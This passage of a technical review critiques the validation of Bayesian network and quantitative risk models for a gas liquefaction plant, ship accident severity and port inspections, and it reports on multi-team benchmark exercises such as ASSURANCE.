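Rathnayaka compared the barrier model with the plant's record, but only checked the order of event types by frequency. In both, near misses are the most common, followed by mishaps, incidents and accidents. Rathnayaka concludes that the model can represent real accidents, but any set of barriers that each work more than half the time would produce this order.

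The published counts allow a stricter test that excludes "safe" events, the kind staff are least likely to record. These made up 94 of the 324 events in 2008 and 2009. The table divides the other 230 in the proportions that the fault tree probabilities imply.

| Outcome | Last barrier to fail | Expected events | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Release | 216 | 162 |
| Mishap | Dispersion | 12.7 | 46 |
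| Incident | Ignition | 1.5 | 19 |
| Accident | Escalation | 0.04 | 3 |

The model predicts too few serious events, by a factor of 13 for incidents and about 74 for accidents, which are more severe. Three accidents is a small sample, but if the expected number were 0.04, the chance of three or more would be about one in 90,000. *Accident modeling approach for safety assessment in an LNG processing facility* (Rathnayaka, Khan and Amyotte, 2012) adds barriers for human error and management, but the expected number of accidents is still below 0.1.

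Staff may also have left many near misses unrecorded, which would explain part of the gap but not all of it, because the gap remains among the 68 events that got past the dispersion barrier. For these, the fault trees imply 7 incidents and 0.2 accidents, whereas the plant had 19 incidents and 3 accidents.

### Updates that moved the wrong way

The model is supposed to correct such errors by using Bayes' theorem to update each barrier's failure probability. The thesis's ten-month table shows that, by October 2009, the dispersion barrier had failed in 52 of the 166 events that reached it (31%). This is about five times the fault tree's estimate of 6.16%, so the estimate should have risen. In the simpler of Rathnayaka's two calculations, it fell to 2.9%. The estimates for the ignition and escalation barriers also fell, although both had failed more often than expected. The estimated accident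 probability dropped from 9.3 to 0.9 in a million, even though the plant had two accidents during the ten months.

The published figure for the dispersion barrier can be reproduced as follows:

0.0616 × 0.313 / (0.0616 × 0.313 + 0.9384 × 0.687) = 0.029

The calculation uses the observed failure rate, 0.313, as the probability of the data if the barrier fails, and its complement, 0.687, as the probability of the data if the barrier works. Any failure rate below 50% therefore counts as evidence that the barrier works, even if it is far above the original estimate.

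Rathnayaka's other calculation uses the standard method of representing each barrier's failure probability by a distribution and updating it with the observed failures and successes. It raised the accident probability from 11 to 157 in a million. The two final results, from the same plant and the same ten months, differ by a factor of 170. Yet Rathnayaka writes that comparing the two approaches "did not show significant deviation", and treats this as further evidence that the model suits real applications.

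### Baksh's network version

In another master's thesis, *Predictive Accident Modeling Through Bayesian Network*, Baksh (2013) turned SHIPP into a Bayesian network. The network has seven barriers, including damage control, human factors and management, and adds "catastrophe" as an outcome. Baksh, Khan and colleagues (2015) published a version in a journal as *Network based approach for predictive accident modelling*. Both theses, like many of the published process networks, come from Memorial University of Newfoundland.

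Baksh's criterion for accepting the network was that its probabilities should closely match those of SHIPP, before and after updating with the same plant's data. Baksh did not forecast any later events. The tank studies used the same kind of validation.

Before updating, the event tree gives a probability of 0.4 in a million for a catastrophe, the worst outcome. The network gives 1.8 in a million from the same barrier probabilities, 4.5 times as high. This is partly because the two models define a catastrophe differently. If all five technical barriers fail but the human and management barriers hold, the outcome is an accident in the event tree but a catastrophe in the network. A comparison meant to verify the conversion should have explained this difference, but Baksh describes the two sets of results as closely matching.

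The match after updating is between different quantities, because SHIPP's figures for the tenth month are based on all events in the first ten months, while Baksh's are based only on events in the tenth. Not all of the figures match, either. The network's probability of an incident is nearly twice SHIPP's, and its probability of an accident is zero, compared with 0.9 in a million in SHIPP.

That zero results from Baksh's updating method, which multiplies the original probability of each outcome by that outcome's share of the month's events, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In October 2008, one of the plant's seven events was an accident, and the updated accident probability fell from 14.6 to 7.0 in a million. It was also below its original value in the other two months with an accident, and it was zero in the 21 months without one. The updated catastrophe probability was zero in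 all 24 months because no catastrophe happened. If one had happened in the following month, the network's logarithmic score would have been infinitely bad. Baksh lists testing on new data as future work.

### From minor events to major accidents

Rathnayaka studies small events because they are common enough to count and they precede major accidents. A good forecast of small events would help a plant manager plan repairs, and it would support the estimate for the first barrier. But because a near miss happens when one barrier fails and the next one works, the frequency of near misses provides little evidence about whether the barriers share a weakness that could make them all fail together, as they do in a major accident.

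An example using the plant's own barrier probabilities shows how little. Suppose the plant is in a bad state 1% of the time, perhaps because of a power failure or a badly managed restart, and each barrier then has a 50% chance of failing. Suppose also that the barriers are slightly more reliable the rest of the time, so that each one's overall failure probability stays the same.

| | Independent barriers | Shared bad state |
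|---|---|---|
| Release barrier fails | 5.27% | 5.27% |
| Near miss | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Accident | 9 in a million | 631 in a million |

Separate tests of each barrier would give the same results in both cases. The number of near misses would differ by only 4%, but accidents would be 68 times as common. A model that ignored the bad state could predict near misses accurately for years and still get the accident probability badly wrong.

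Rathnayaka lists independence among the model's assumptions and recommends a Bayesian network as a way to remove it. A network does this only if the modeller draws arcs to represent the dependence. Baksh's network has arcs from the barriers to the outcomes but none between the barriers, so their failures are still independent. Both models also treat management as an independent barrier, although poor management is an obvious reason for several other barriers to fail at once.

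Minor and major events may also have different causes. In one near miss in January 2009, steam hammering loosened a valve cover, which fell 15 metres. The plant could prevent every such fall without making a large gas fire less likely. Counting catastrophes directly doesn't help either, because the plant had none from 2007 to 2009. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one catastrophe a year, which is far too high to show that the plant is safe.

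The events in between are more informative, because several barriers have already failed in them. Of the 68 events in 2008 and 2009 that got past the dispersion barrier, 22 (32%) also got past the ignition barrier, three times the fault tree's estimate of 10.6%. The estimate may be too low, or the ignition barrier may fail more often when the barriers before it have failed. Routine tests of the ignition barrier could distinguish the two explanations. The analyst would need to correct the fault tree if the tests found the barrier out of order about 32% of the time, but if they found it out of order only 10.6% of the time, the network would need an arc between the barriers or a common cause for their failures.

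## Ship accident and inspection networks tested on held-out records

The gas liquefaction plant had three accidents in two years, too few to estimate a network's probability tables. Maritime agencies publish investigation reports on thousands of ship accidents, enough for researchers to hold some back for testing. However, few of the published studies clearly kept their test records separate from their training data.

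Two studies cover accidents around the world. *Analysis of factors affecting the severity of marine accidents* (Cao, Wang and colleagues) uses reports from seven national agencies, and *A data-driven Bayesian network model for risk influencing factors quantification* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a global accident database. *Bulk carrier accident severity analysis in Australian waters* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2024) covers ships that carry loose cargo such as iron ore, and *Assessing the Accident Severity Level of Passenger Vessels in Indonesia* (Faishal, Waskito and colleagues, 2025) covers large steel ferries. *Dynamic evolution of maritime accidents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines how accidents changed over a decade.

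| Study | Accident records | Outcome | Test records | Checks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 1,294, from 2000 to 2019 | Severity, 3 levels | None described, apart from one later accident | Axioms; discrimination of 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Ma and colleagues | 80, from 2000 to 2022 | Severity, 4 levels | 16, plus two other accidents | 14 of 16 right |
| Faishal and colleagues | 46 | Severity, 3 levels | None | Axioms |
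| Jiang and colleagues | 55,469, from 2002 to 2022 | Accident type | None mentioned in the abstract | Sensitivity analysis |
| Li and colleagues | 362, from 2017 to 2021 | Accident type, 9 kinds | 72, perhaps also used to build the network; one later accident | 66 of 72 right; axioms |

### How a tree-augmented network learns from records

All five teams used a tree-augmented naive Bayes network, which extends a simpler design. In a plain naive Bayes network, the outcome is the only parent of every factor. If S is the severity of an accident and R1 to Rn are factors such as ship type and visibility, then

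P(S, R1, …, Rn) = P(S) × P(R1 | S) × … × P(Rn | S)

This formula assumes that, among accidents of equal severity, the factors are independent. The assumption often fails, and the network then counts the same evidence twice. In Cao and colleagues' data, 39.5% of accidents are "very serious", meaning that someone died or disappeared, the ship was lost, or a major oil spill occurred. The share is 61.1% for ships under 500 gross tons and 62.9% for ships with engines under 750 kW. A naive Bayes network would combine these figures into an 80% probability that an accident involving a small ship with a small engine is very serious. But small ships usually have small engines, so the engine's power adds little information to the ship's size. If the two always went together, the correct probability would be about 62%.

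A tree-augmented network reduces this error by allowing each factor one more parent besides the outcome. Engine power can then depend on both severity and tonnage. The software chooses these extra links in four steps:

1. It calculates, for every pair of factors, how much information one gives about the other among accidents of the same severity.
2. It selects the links with the largest total information that connect all the factors without forming a loop.
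3. It gives each link a direction, so that no factor has more than one parent among the other factors.
4. It adds an arrow from severity to every factor.

The measure in the first step is conditional mutual information:

I(Ri; Rj | S) = Σ P(ri, rj, s) log₂ [P(ri, rj | s) / (P(ri | s) P(rj | s))]

Cao and colleagues' 35 factors form 595 possible pairs, and the tree keeps 34 of them. The software then estimates each probability table from the records. To classify a new accident, it multiplies the relevant probabilities for each severity level and rescales the results to add up to 1.

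The arrows in such a network don't represent causes. They run from severity to ship type, for example, although the severity of an accident can't affect what type of ship was involved. The network can show that accidents to ships with small engines are more often very serious, but concluding that fitting larger engines would save lives would require a causal argument from outside the network.

### Accuracy when one outcome is common

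Suppose 80 of 100 accidents are minor and 20 are serious. A model that labels every accident as minor is 80% accurate but misses all the serious ones. Another model correctly identifies 15 of the serious accidents and mislabels 20 minor ones as serious. It is only 75% accurate, but a rescue service could use it to decide where to send its boats first.

A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the accuracy with the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model uses each answer:

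kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first model's chance agreement is 80%, so its kappa is 0. The second model predicts "minor" 65 times and "serious" 35 times, so its chance agreement is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59 and its kappa is 0.39.

Ma and colleagues divided 80 Australian reports into 64 for building the network and 16 for testing it. The network classified severity correctly in 14 of the 16, an accuracy of 87.5%, with a kappa of 0.81. Always predicting "minor", the most common severity in the full database, would have been correct for only five of the 16, so the network did not reach this accuracy by predicting one common outcome every time.

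Sixteen accidents are still very few. The conventional 95% interval for 14 correct answers out of 16 runs from about 62% to 98%. The test also included no catastrophic accidents, meaning those with several deaths or the loss of the ship, so the network's performance on the accidents that matter most is unknown. The database has only three such accidents, and a random selection of 16 reports would miss all three about half the time.

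### More probabilities than accidents

The ferry study's network can fit the records too closely, which is the opposite of the first model's problem above. Even if each of its 17 factors had only two states, the network would need 101 free probabilities with three severity levels, more than twice the number of accidents. It would need two for severity, three for the factor at the root of the tree, and six for each of the other 16 factors, one for every combination of severity and the parent factor's state.

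The real network is larger because some factors have up to six states. A complete tree with those states would need at least 185 free probabilities, although experts removed some of the links. The software can estimate all the probabilities from 46 records because every accident contributes to every table. But to fill the table for a factor with a two-state parent, it divides the 46 accidents among six groups, an average of fewer than eight each.

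Some of the published probabilities rest on a single accident. Faishal and colleagues report a 100% chance that an accident to a ship at anchor is "serious", the middle severity level, which leaves no chance of a minor one. Their percentages for the different ship operations are consistent with only one accident at anchor among the 46.

That accident also affects the ranking of factors. Faishal and colleagues rank them by "true risk influence", which is half the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of a severity level across a factor's states. Ship operation came first, with an average of 39.1, followed by accident type with 32.3. Without the one accident at anchor, the average for ship operation falls to about 33. The average for accident type should have been 36.4, because the published calculation gives the average of 31.8 and 50 as 28.4 instead of 40.9. Accident type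 would then rank first, but its score also depends on a single case, the only accident classed as "other", so a ferry company that used this ranking to set its safety budget would be relying on two accidents.

Chance can also make an irrelevant factor look informative. If a factor with a states has nothing to do with an outcome with b states, the mutual information calculated from N records will still average roughly

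(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The ferry study divides the day into six periods, so time of day would show about 0.16 bits even if it were unrelated to severity. Faishal and colleagues selected factors for further analysis if they exceeded the average of 0.134 bits, which time of day would often do by chance. Its observed value was 0.258 bits, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 9% of the time. Faishal and colleagues suggest that crew fatigue explains why accidents between 04:00 and 08:00 were so often very serious, but the percentages imply only eight accidents in that period, seven of them very serious.

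A larger database reduces this problem but does not remove it. Cao and colleagues had 28 times as many records, but their factors include the month, with 12 states, and ship type, with ten. Chance alone would give this pair about 0.17 bits of mutual information conditional on severity, which has three levels. The software linked the month to ship type, the crew's communication and the ship's seaworthiness. Five maritime experts reviewed the network and removed these three links and seven others. They kept the month in the network, where its mutual information with severity is 0.0130 bits, compared with about 0.0123 expected by chance.

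Faishal and colleagues checked their network with the three axioms and said that too few data were available for a predictive test. They could still have cross-validated it by holding out one accident at a time. Half the accidents were very serious, so always predicting "very serious" would be right 23 times. The network would need about 30 correct predictions to beat that baseline by more than chance could easily explain. The test would be rough, but it would address their first research question, how well the method performs with little data.

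### Test records that helped to build the network

Ma and colleagues kept 16 of their 80 reports for testing but used all 80 to choose their factors. They started with 33 candidates and used a chi-square test to select those related to severity. If severe accidents in the test set happened to occur at night, that pattern would have made "time of day" more likely to be selected, and the network could then predict those same accidents better.

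The effect should be small if the selection was strict. Ma and colleagues set a significance level of 1%, at which 33 irrelevant candidates would produce 0.33 false selections on average. But the published figures do not fit that level. For accident type, the factor they found most important, they report a chi-square value of 23.97 with 15 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.007. The correct p-value is about 0.07, so accident type should have failed the test. Lookout had the highest chi-square value, but in the finished network, knowing it removes only 0.6% of the uncertainty about severity.

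The published network also seems to have been fitted to the test reports, because its probabilities match whole numbers of accidents out of 80 rather than 64. For example, its 23.75% probability for collisions equals 19 out of 80. Ma and colleagues may have refitted the network to all the data after testing it, as modellers often do. If so, readers need to know that the 14 correct predictions came from the earlier version.

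The separation between training and test records is more doubtful in Li and colleagues' study. They randomly selected 72 of their 362 accidents as a test set and classified 66 correctly (91.7%), but do not say that they excluded those 72 when building the network. The results for flooding suggest that they did not exclude them. The database contains only three flooding accidents, and the network correctly identified the two in the test set. If those two had been held back, the network would have learned to distinguish flooding from eight other accident types using one example.

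They also built a separate network for each year and report an accuracy of 95.8% for 2017 and 100% for each of the next four years, which they interpret as a positive trend in prediction. But an average year had only 72 accidents, and the table for ship type alone needs 80 free probabilities if there are eight accident types, as in 2017. A network with more probabilities than records can reproduce most of the records used to build it, so a perfect score on so little data is more likely to reflect overfitting than predictive skill.

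In the same study, Li and colleagues compared how well severity is predicted by a tree-augmented network and by a layered one, in which severity depends only on accident type. For two sets of conditions, the tree-augmented network gave probabilities of 99.4% and 98.7% for a very serious accident, while the layered network gave 74.7% and 89.2%. Only three accidents in the database matched the conditions, and all were very serious. Li and colleagues conclude that the tree-augmented network predicts severity better, but a model that gave every accident a 100% probability of being very serious would have beaten both networks on these three accidents.

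Cao and colleagues measured discrimination, for which chance level is 0.5. The network that the software learned scored between 0.74 and 0.80 for the three severity levels, and between 0.87 and 0.91 after the experts had removed ten links. Removing links makes a network less flexible, which usually worsens its fit to the records used to build it. Removing accidental links can improve predictions for new records, but Cao and colleagues do not describe a separate test set, so the large increase remains unexplained. They also revised the probability tables with the experts' help, which may have contributed to the increase.

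Any later test of this network on held-out records will need to keep records from the same accident in the same set. Cao and colleagues describe the 1,294 records as ships in one place and as investigation reports in another. If each record is a ship, a collision between two ships produces two records with the same severity, date and weather. A random split could then put one ship in the training set and the other in the test set, and the network could predict the second by matching it to the first.

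Some tests used accidents that were not in the databases. Cao and colleagues entered the details of the *Key Bora*, a chemical tanker that ran aground off the Isle of Skye in 2020, and their network gave a 74.6% probability to the correct severity level, the lowest. Ma and colleagues tested two more accidents, and Li and colleagues tested one collision. All four results agreed with the reports, but these are replays of selected accidents and have the same limits as the replays of the dragged anchor and the Adriatic groundings.

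Jiang and colleagues had by far the most data and could have run the most convincing test. Holding back a fifth of their 55,469 accidents would have let them estimate the network's accuracy to within one percentage point, but their abstract mentions only sensitivity analysis. The abstract of a conference paper by the same team, *A data-driven Bayesian Network for risk modeling and causal analysis* (2024), also mentions "model validation" but doesn't name a method. *Probabilistic Modeling of Maritime Accident Scenarios Leveraging Bayesian Network Techniques* (2023) reports a similar network, built from 5,660 accidents between 2005 and 2020 and checked with sensitivity analysis and historical accident records. That description could fit either a large held-out test or a replay of a few accidents.

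### Factors known only after the accident

In Cao and colleagues' network, accident type is the most informative factor for predicting severity, but the two are partly related by definition. The network gives an 83.8% probability of a very serious accident when a ship capsizes or sinks. However, an accident counts as very serious if the ship is lost, and a ship that has sunk usually is lost. Even perfect separation of training and test records would not remove this overlap.

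Hindsight can have a similar effect. Ma and colleagues read each investigation report and recorded whether the crew's "emergency handling" was good or bad. They rated it bad in 80% of the accidents and found it to be the second most important factor. Both the investigators who described the crew's response and the researchers who classified it knew how the accident had ended. If they judged the same response more harshly after a death than after minor hull damage, the factor partly reflects the outcome it is used to predict. A held-out test cannot detect this because the researchers judged the test accidents in the same way.

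These networks can still help an investigator find patterns in past accidents. But a harbour master predicting how severe an accident to an approaching ship would be does not yet know the type of accident or how the crew will respond. A relevant test for the harbour master would use only facts available beforehand, such as ship type, tonnage, visibility and time of day. None of the five studies reports an accuracy figure for such a test.

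### Severity is not the chance of an accident

All these networks learn from accident records alone. Given that an accident has happened, they can estimate its severity or type, but they cannot estimate the probability of an accident because the records include no safe voyages.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that older, smaller ships in the North Atlantic, registered outside the "flags of convenience", "have a higher probability of accidents". Accident records can show only that such ships have more accidents than others, perhaps because there are more of them or they sail more often. If small ships had 600 accidents in 120,000 voyages and large ships had 400 in 40,000, small ships would account for 60% of the accidents, but their accident rate would be 0.5%, half that of the large ships. To compare the risks, an analyst has to count voyages, much as Rawson and Brito counted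 years of wind farm operation.

Ma and colleagues chose bulk carriers partly because they were involved in 38% of Australian accidents over a decade. But Australia is the world's leading exporter of iron ore, which travels in bulk carriers, so a high share is to be expected even if these ships are unusually safe.

The severity figures depend on which accidents the agencies investigate. If agencies are more likely to investigate a sinking than a scraped hull, severe accidents will be overrepresented in their reports. In Cao and colleagues' records, 39.5% of accidents were very serious. If the true share among all accidents, investigated or not, were 10%, and selection depended only on severity, the probability that an accident involving a ship with a small engine is very serious would fall from 62.9% to about 22%. Test records from the same agencies would have the same excess of severe accidents,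 so the network could look well calibrated in the test and still overestimate this probability by a factor of nearly three for the accidents that a coastguard deals with every day.

### Whether the relationships last

A network that predicted past accidents well may predict later ones poorly if ships, crews or trade routes change. Li and colleagues examined this by comparing their network for 2017 to 2021 with an earlier one for 2012 to 2017. They entered the same ship conditions into both, including age over 20 years, high speed and poor ergonomic design. The earlier network gave an 82.2% probability that the accident was a collision. The later one gave 6.8%, and its most likely accident was a capsize, at 38.1%. In bad weather at night near a port, the most likely accident changed from grounding (63.5%) to sinking (50.6%).

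Li and colleagues suggest that modern navigation equipment has made collisions less likely, but the two networks also differ in their data and structure. The earlier one is a naive Bayes network with 16 factors and used 161 accidents investigated by British and Canadian agencies. The later one is a tree-augmented network with 23 factors and used a global database of 362 accidents. Any of these differences could change which accident is most likely. The results for such specific conditions also rest on very few cases. Li and colleagues found only one accident that matched a full set of ship conditions for their severity comparison.

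At least one definition seems to have changed too. In the earlier data, every ship was at either normal speed (87.1%) or high speed (12.9%). In the later data, these two categories cover only 51.2%, so nearly half the accidents must be in a category that the earlier study did not use. Li and colleagues report the 56.5-point fall in the share at normal speed as part of a trend towards faster ships. They also note that the share of accidents in poor weather fell from 40.3% to 36.3%, and attribute this to better forecasts and stronger ships. With samples of 161 and 362, chance could easily produce a four-point difference.

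In *COVID crisis-aware maritime risk assessment*, Li, Jiao and colleagues compared accidents before the pandemic (2017 to 2019) with accidents during it (2020 and 2021). Both sets came from the same two databases, and the team analysed them with a tree-augmented network. This removes two of the differences that spoiled the earlier comparison, though others remain. The pandemic changed how many ships sailed and where they went, so a change in the pattern of accidents may reflect a change in traffic. The team also wanted to evaluate existing safety measures, which is difficult without comparable ships that did not adopt them.

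Sample size also limits this kind of comparison. The earlier study found 362 usable accidents in the same two databases for the same five years. If they were spread evenly over time, about 217 would be from before the pandemic and 145 from during it. If one type of accident made up 15% of the total, its share could then rise or fall by about seven percentage points between the periods by chance alone.

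Neither comparison tests whether a network built from older records can predict new accidents. To test that, researchers would build a network from the earlier period, leave it unchanged, and score its predictions for the later one. A random split cannot replace this test because it mixes records from both periods. Suppose 40% of night accidents were severe in the first half of the records and 20% in the second. After a random split, the figure would be about 30% in both the training and test sets, so the network would appear well calibrated even though the next year's figure might be 20%. Jiang and colleagues' database covers two decades, so a team could build a network from the first 15 years and test it on the last five.

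### Port inspections

Inspection records accumulate much faster than accident records. Under port state control, officials board foreign ships, record any deficiencies, and may detain a ship until its owner repairs them. A port cannot inspect every ship, so it needs a rule for selecting the ones most likely to be unsafe.

Several teams have built Bayesian networks to analyse ship detentions. Ma and colleagues describe one by Yang and others (2018), who used inspection records from the Paris Memorandum, an agreement between maritime authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic. Their network identifies the main factors in a detention and calculates the detention rate. In another network, by Wang and others (2021), the most important factor was the ship's safety status. Port officials could compare a predicted detention rate with the next year's inspection results, which is impossible for a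 predicted explosion rate.

A port's existing rule for choosing which ships to inspect is also a natural benchmark for a network. Suppose 10,000 ships visit a port in a year, and officials would detain 500 of them if they inspected them all, but they have time for only 1,000 inspections. Choosing ships at random, they would find about 50 of those 500. If they would find 100 with the existing rule and 150 with a network, the network is a 50% improvement. Provided the two methods chose different ships, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so one year of inspections would be enough to show which method was better.

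The size of such an improvement depends on how many ships the port inspects. If officials had time for 5,000 inspections, the existing rule might find 400 unsafe ships and the network 430, a gain of only 7.5%. With 10,000 inspections, both would find all 500 unsafe ships. A percentage improvement therefore means little unless the researchers state the number of inspections and the rule they compared the network with.

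A comparison based on old records is also limited because the port knows the condition only of the ships it inspected. Suppose the existing rule favours old ships, and the network would replace 400 of them with newer ships that have changed owners several times. The port did not inspect those 400 newer ships, so it does not know how many were unsafe. Testing the network only on inspected ships would measure how well it ranks the ships that the old rule chose. A port could solve this by inspecting some ships at random. With 500 random inspections, it would expect to find about 25 unsafe ships, enough for a rough check of both methods on the whole fleet.

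Inspection results are also a proxy for accidents, which are what ports want to prevent. A detention is an official's decision, and one official may detain a ship that another would release. A network could learn a strict port's detention practices and predict its detentions accurately without predicting accidents. To test whether detentions are linked to accidents, researchers would need to follow inspected ships, including those that passed, and count their later accidents. Accidents are rare, so this would take far longer than testing the predicted detention rate.

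## What happens when independent teams analyse the same plant

A benchmark exercise tests risk analysis without waiting for accidents. Several teams separately analyse the same installation, and the organisers compare their results. If one team expects a gas release every 270 years and another expects one every 6.7 million years, at most one of them can be close to the truth. The comparison cannot show which team that is, or whether any team is right.

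From 1988 to 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated an early exercise in which 11 teams from several countries analysed the same plant (Amendola, Contini and Ziomas, 1992). According to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the teams' final results differed very widely, but the organisers could not trace the sources of the differences in enough detail. The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory ran a second exercise, called ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001 to find those sources.

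### Seven teams and one ammonia store

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of ASSURANCE, in which seven teams from six countries analysed a real ammonia store. The teams included Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of Bologna. The store had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a loading station for trucks. All the teams had the same documents, a two-day visit to the plant and a chance to question its staff. The organisers changed the descriptions of the surroundings and weather to keep the plant anonymous. They also assumed a denser population than the real one, partly because the real one might have hidden differences between the teams' results.

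Each team used its own methods. Two relied on generic failure rates, and four combined such rates with details of the plant in fault trees, event trees or both. The seventh team counted the safety barriers that would have to fail, instead of calculating frequencies. All the teams examined the same 11 releases, and the six that calculated frequencies later recalculated them with some shared assumptions. The table shows six of the 11 releases.

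| Release | First estimates, per million years | Highest / lowest | Highest / lowest after the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 0.02 to 400 | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 0.034 to 230 | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 0.15 to 3,700 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 to 5,800 | 1,400 | 620 |
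| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 0.01 to 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 0.0015 to 0.23 | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the rerun reduced the gaps to a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. This overstates the improvement, since the estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart. One team raised its tank estimate more than 600-fold, and the report does not explain why.

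Rae and colleagues conclude that the accuracy claim is false, mainly on the evidence of the European exercises. In ASSURANCE, the teams' results differed by a factor of more than 1,000 for four of the 11 releases at first, and for two after the rerun. The teams had taken different facts from the same documents.

### Which assumptions caused the spread

The 10-inch pipe shows how the gaps arose. To estimate how often a pipe breaks, an analyst can multiply its length by a failure rate per metre and by the fraction of the year it is in use. Two of the teams made these assumptions:

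| | Lowest estimate | Second-highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 m | 900 m |
| Breaks per metre per year | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million |
| Time in use | 20 hours a year | All year |
| Breaks per million years | 0.023 | 180 |

Multiplying each team's failure rate, pipe length and time in use gives results close to the published estimates of 0.02 and 170. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 8,000. Time in use contributes a factor of 438, pipe length a factor of nine and the failure rates only a factor of two. An engineer at the plant could probably have closed most of this gap by telling both teams how long the pipe was and how often it was used, while better accident statistics would hardly have narrowed it. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the plant staff's limited involvement and the ambiguous wording of the common list.

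For the rerun, every team assumed that 10 metres of pipe were in use for 8,000 hours a year, and their estimates came within a factor of six of each other. The new estimates were not necessarily more accurate. If the pipe was really in use for 20 hours a year, they were all 400 times too high for that pipe.

The rerun was also not a fully independent test, because the teams had discussed their first results at a workshop. The team with the highest estimate had assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours from the start, yet it cut its estimate from 400 to 4.6 per million years. Most of the original estimate came from external impacts, and the team may have changed its mind about those.

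The truck's unloading arm remained a problem because one team broke the event into four causes: a mechanical failure of the arm, a truck moving during unloading, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Generic data covered only the mechanical failure, so the team had to guess the other three, and its guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic and note that the other teams' estimates were much closer together.

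The outlier could still be the best of the six estimates if the other teams' generic rates left out trucks that move off while still connected. Whatever the true frequency is, at most three of the six rerun estimates can be within a factor of three of it. Delivery records could settle the question, because the highest rerun estimate implies about 21 failures in 100,000 deliveries and the lowest implies 0.0015.

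The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. They calculated how far from the plant the ammonia concentration would reach 6,200 parts per million, a level that kills about 1% of people exposed for half an hour. For a ruptured ship's tank in unfavourable weather, their answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Researchers did not yet have a good understanding of how liquid ammonia behaves on water, and the teams assumed that anywhere from 8% to 60% of it would evaporate.

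For the refrigerated tank, the distances ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres, mainly because the teams modelled different events. Some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanished and released its contents at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof would fail.

Analysts may underestimate how much such choices matter. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was considerably narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. An analyst who enters ranges instead of single numbers in a Bayesian network should expect the same problem, because one team's range seldom allows for the choices another team would have made.

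### Safety zones and rankings

The gaps looked smaller once the teams had combined all their scenarios into a map. For new installations, Dutch planners limit the yearly risk of death to one in a million for someone who is always at the same spot. Five teams produced comparable maps, on which the average distance from the plant to this limit ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. Those two distances give zones of 2.1 and 8.8 square kilometres, so a decision about a housing estate could still depend on which team did the work. At the limit for existing installations, which is ten times higher, the distance ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

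Lauridsen and colleagues still report good consensus on the ranking of the releases among the six teams that calculated frequencies. For eight of the 11 releases, all six gave a figure. Every team ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last of these eight, and four ranked the ship's unloading arm first. They agreed less about the truck's unloading arm, which one team ranked first and two ranked sixth, so a manager deciding whether to replace it would have received conflicting advice.

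The team that counted barriers ranked the events very differently. It placed the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely and the failure of the ship's arm among the least likely, because four barriers protect against the arm failing. Its method ignored how strong each barrier was. A single barrier that fails once in a thousand times lets through far fewer events than four barriers that each fail half the time, which together let through one in 16.

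### Closer agreement under common guidelines

RIVM's *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002), a report from the Dutch public health institute, describes an exercise with much closer results. The participants used five sets of methods and software available in the Netherlands to analyse an imaginary plant with vessels, pipes, and flammable and toxic substances. The organisers asked them to follow the "coloured books", Dutch guidelines for calculating the frequencies and effects of accidents.

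Most of the results were within a factor of ten of each other, which RIVM considers a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises. The participants agreed well on events that the coloured books cover and less well where no established method existed. They all departed from the guidelines somewhere, because of their software, for convenience or on principle. RIVM doubts that the authorities would notice such departures in a real application, and concludes that only a legal obligation to follow the books could bring the results much closer together. *Benchmark risk analysis models used in the Netherlands* (Laheij, Ale and Post, 2003) is a conference paper on the same subject.

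Analysts agree partly because they copy the same failure rates from the books, so they would agree even if a rate were wrong. Legally requiring them to use the books would make permits fairer, because two identical plants would get the same answer, but it would not correct a wrong rate.

Agreement between different methods is more informative, though it can also mislead. *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011) applied the British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods to an imaginary liquefied petroleum gas plant. The methods calculate different things, such as deaths or damage to health, but gave similar safety distances. This may be because each method estimates the danger well, or because a stricter definition of harm in one country offsets a lower accident frequency in another.

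These exercises tested quantitative risk analysis in general, and none of the ASSURANCE teams built a Bayesian network, so the results apply to networks only indirectly. A network would not have removed the largest gaps, because it would have combined the same lengths, failure rates and hours of use. The teams could also have disagreed about which arcs to draw.

A benchmark for networks could separate disagreements about the diagram from those about the probability tables. The teams would first build complete networks on their own, then fill in the tables for one agreed diagram. If two teams analysed the gas-release plant and only one included an arc for poor maintenance, their results might be 6.7 and 1.95 explosions in 10,000 years. If the results still differed once both teams used the same diagram, the organisers would know to look for the cause in the tables.

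### Three checks on the risk barometer

Comparing a risk analysis with a parallel one is one of three basic ways to validate it. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) applies all three to the risk barometer, a method that oil and gas companies can use to update a risk estimate while an installation is running. The three checks come from earlier work by Suokas.

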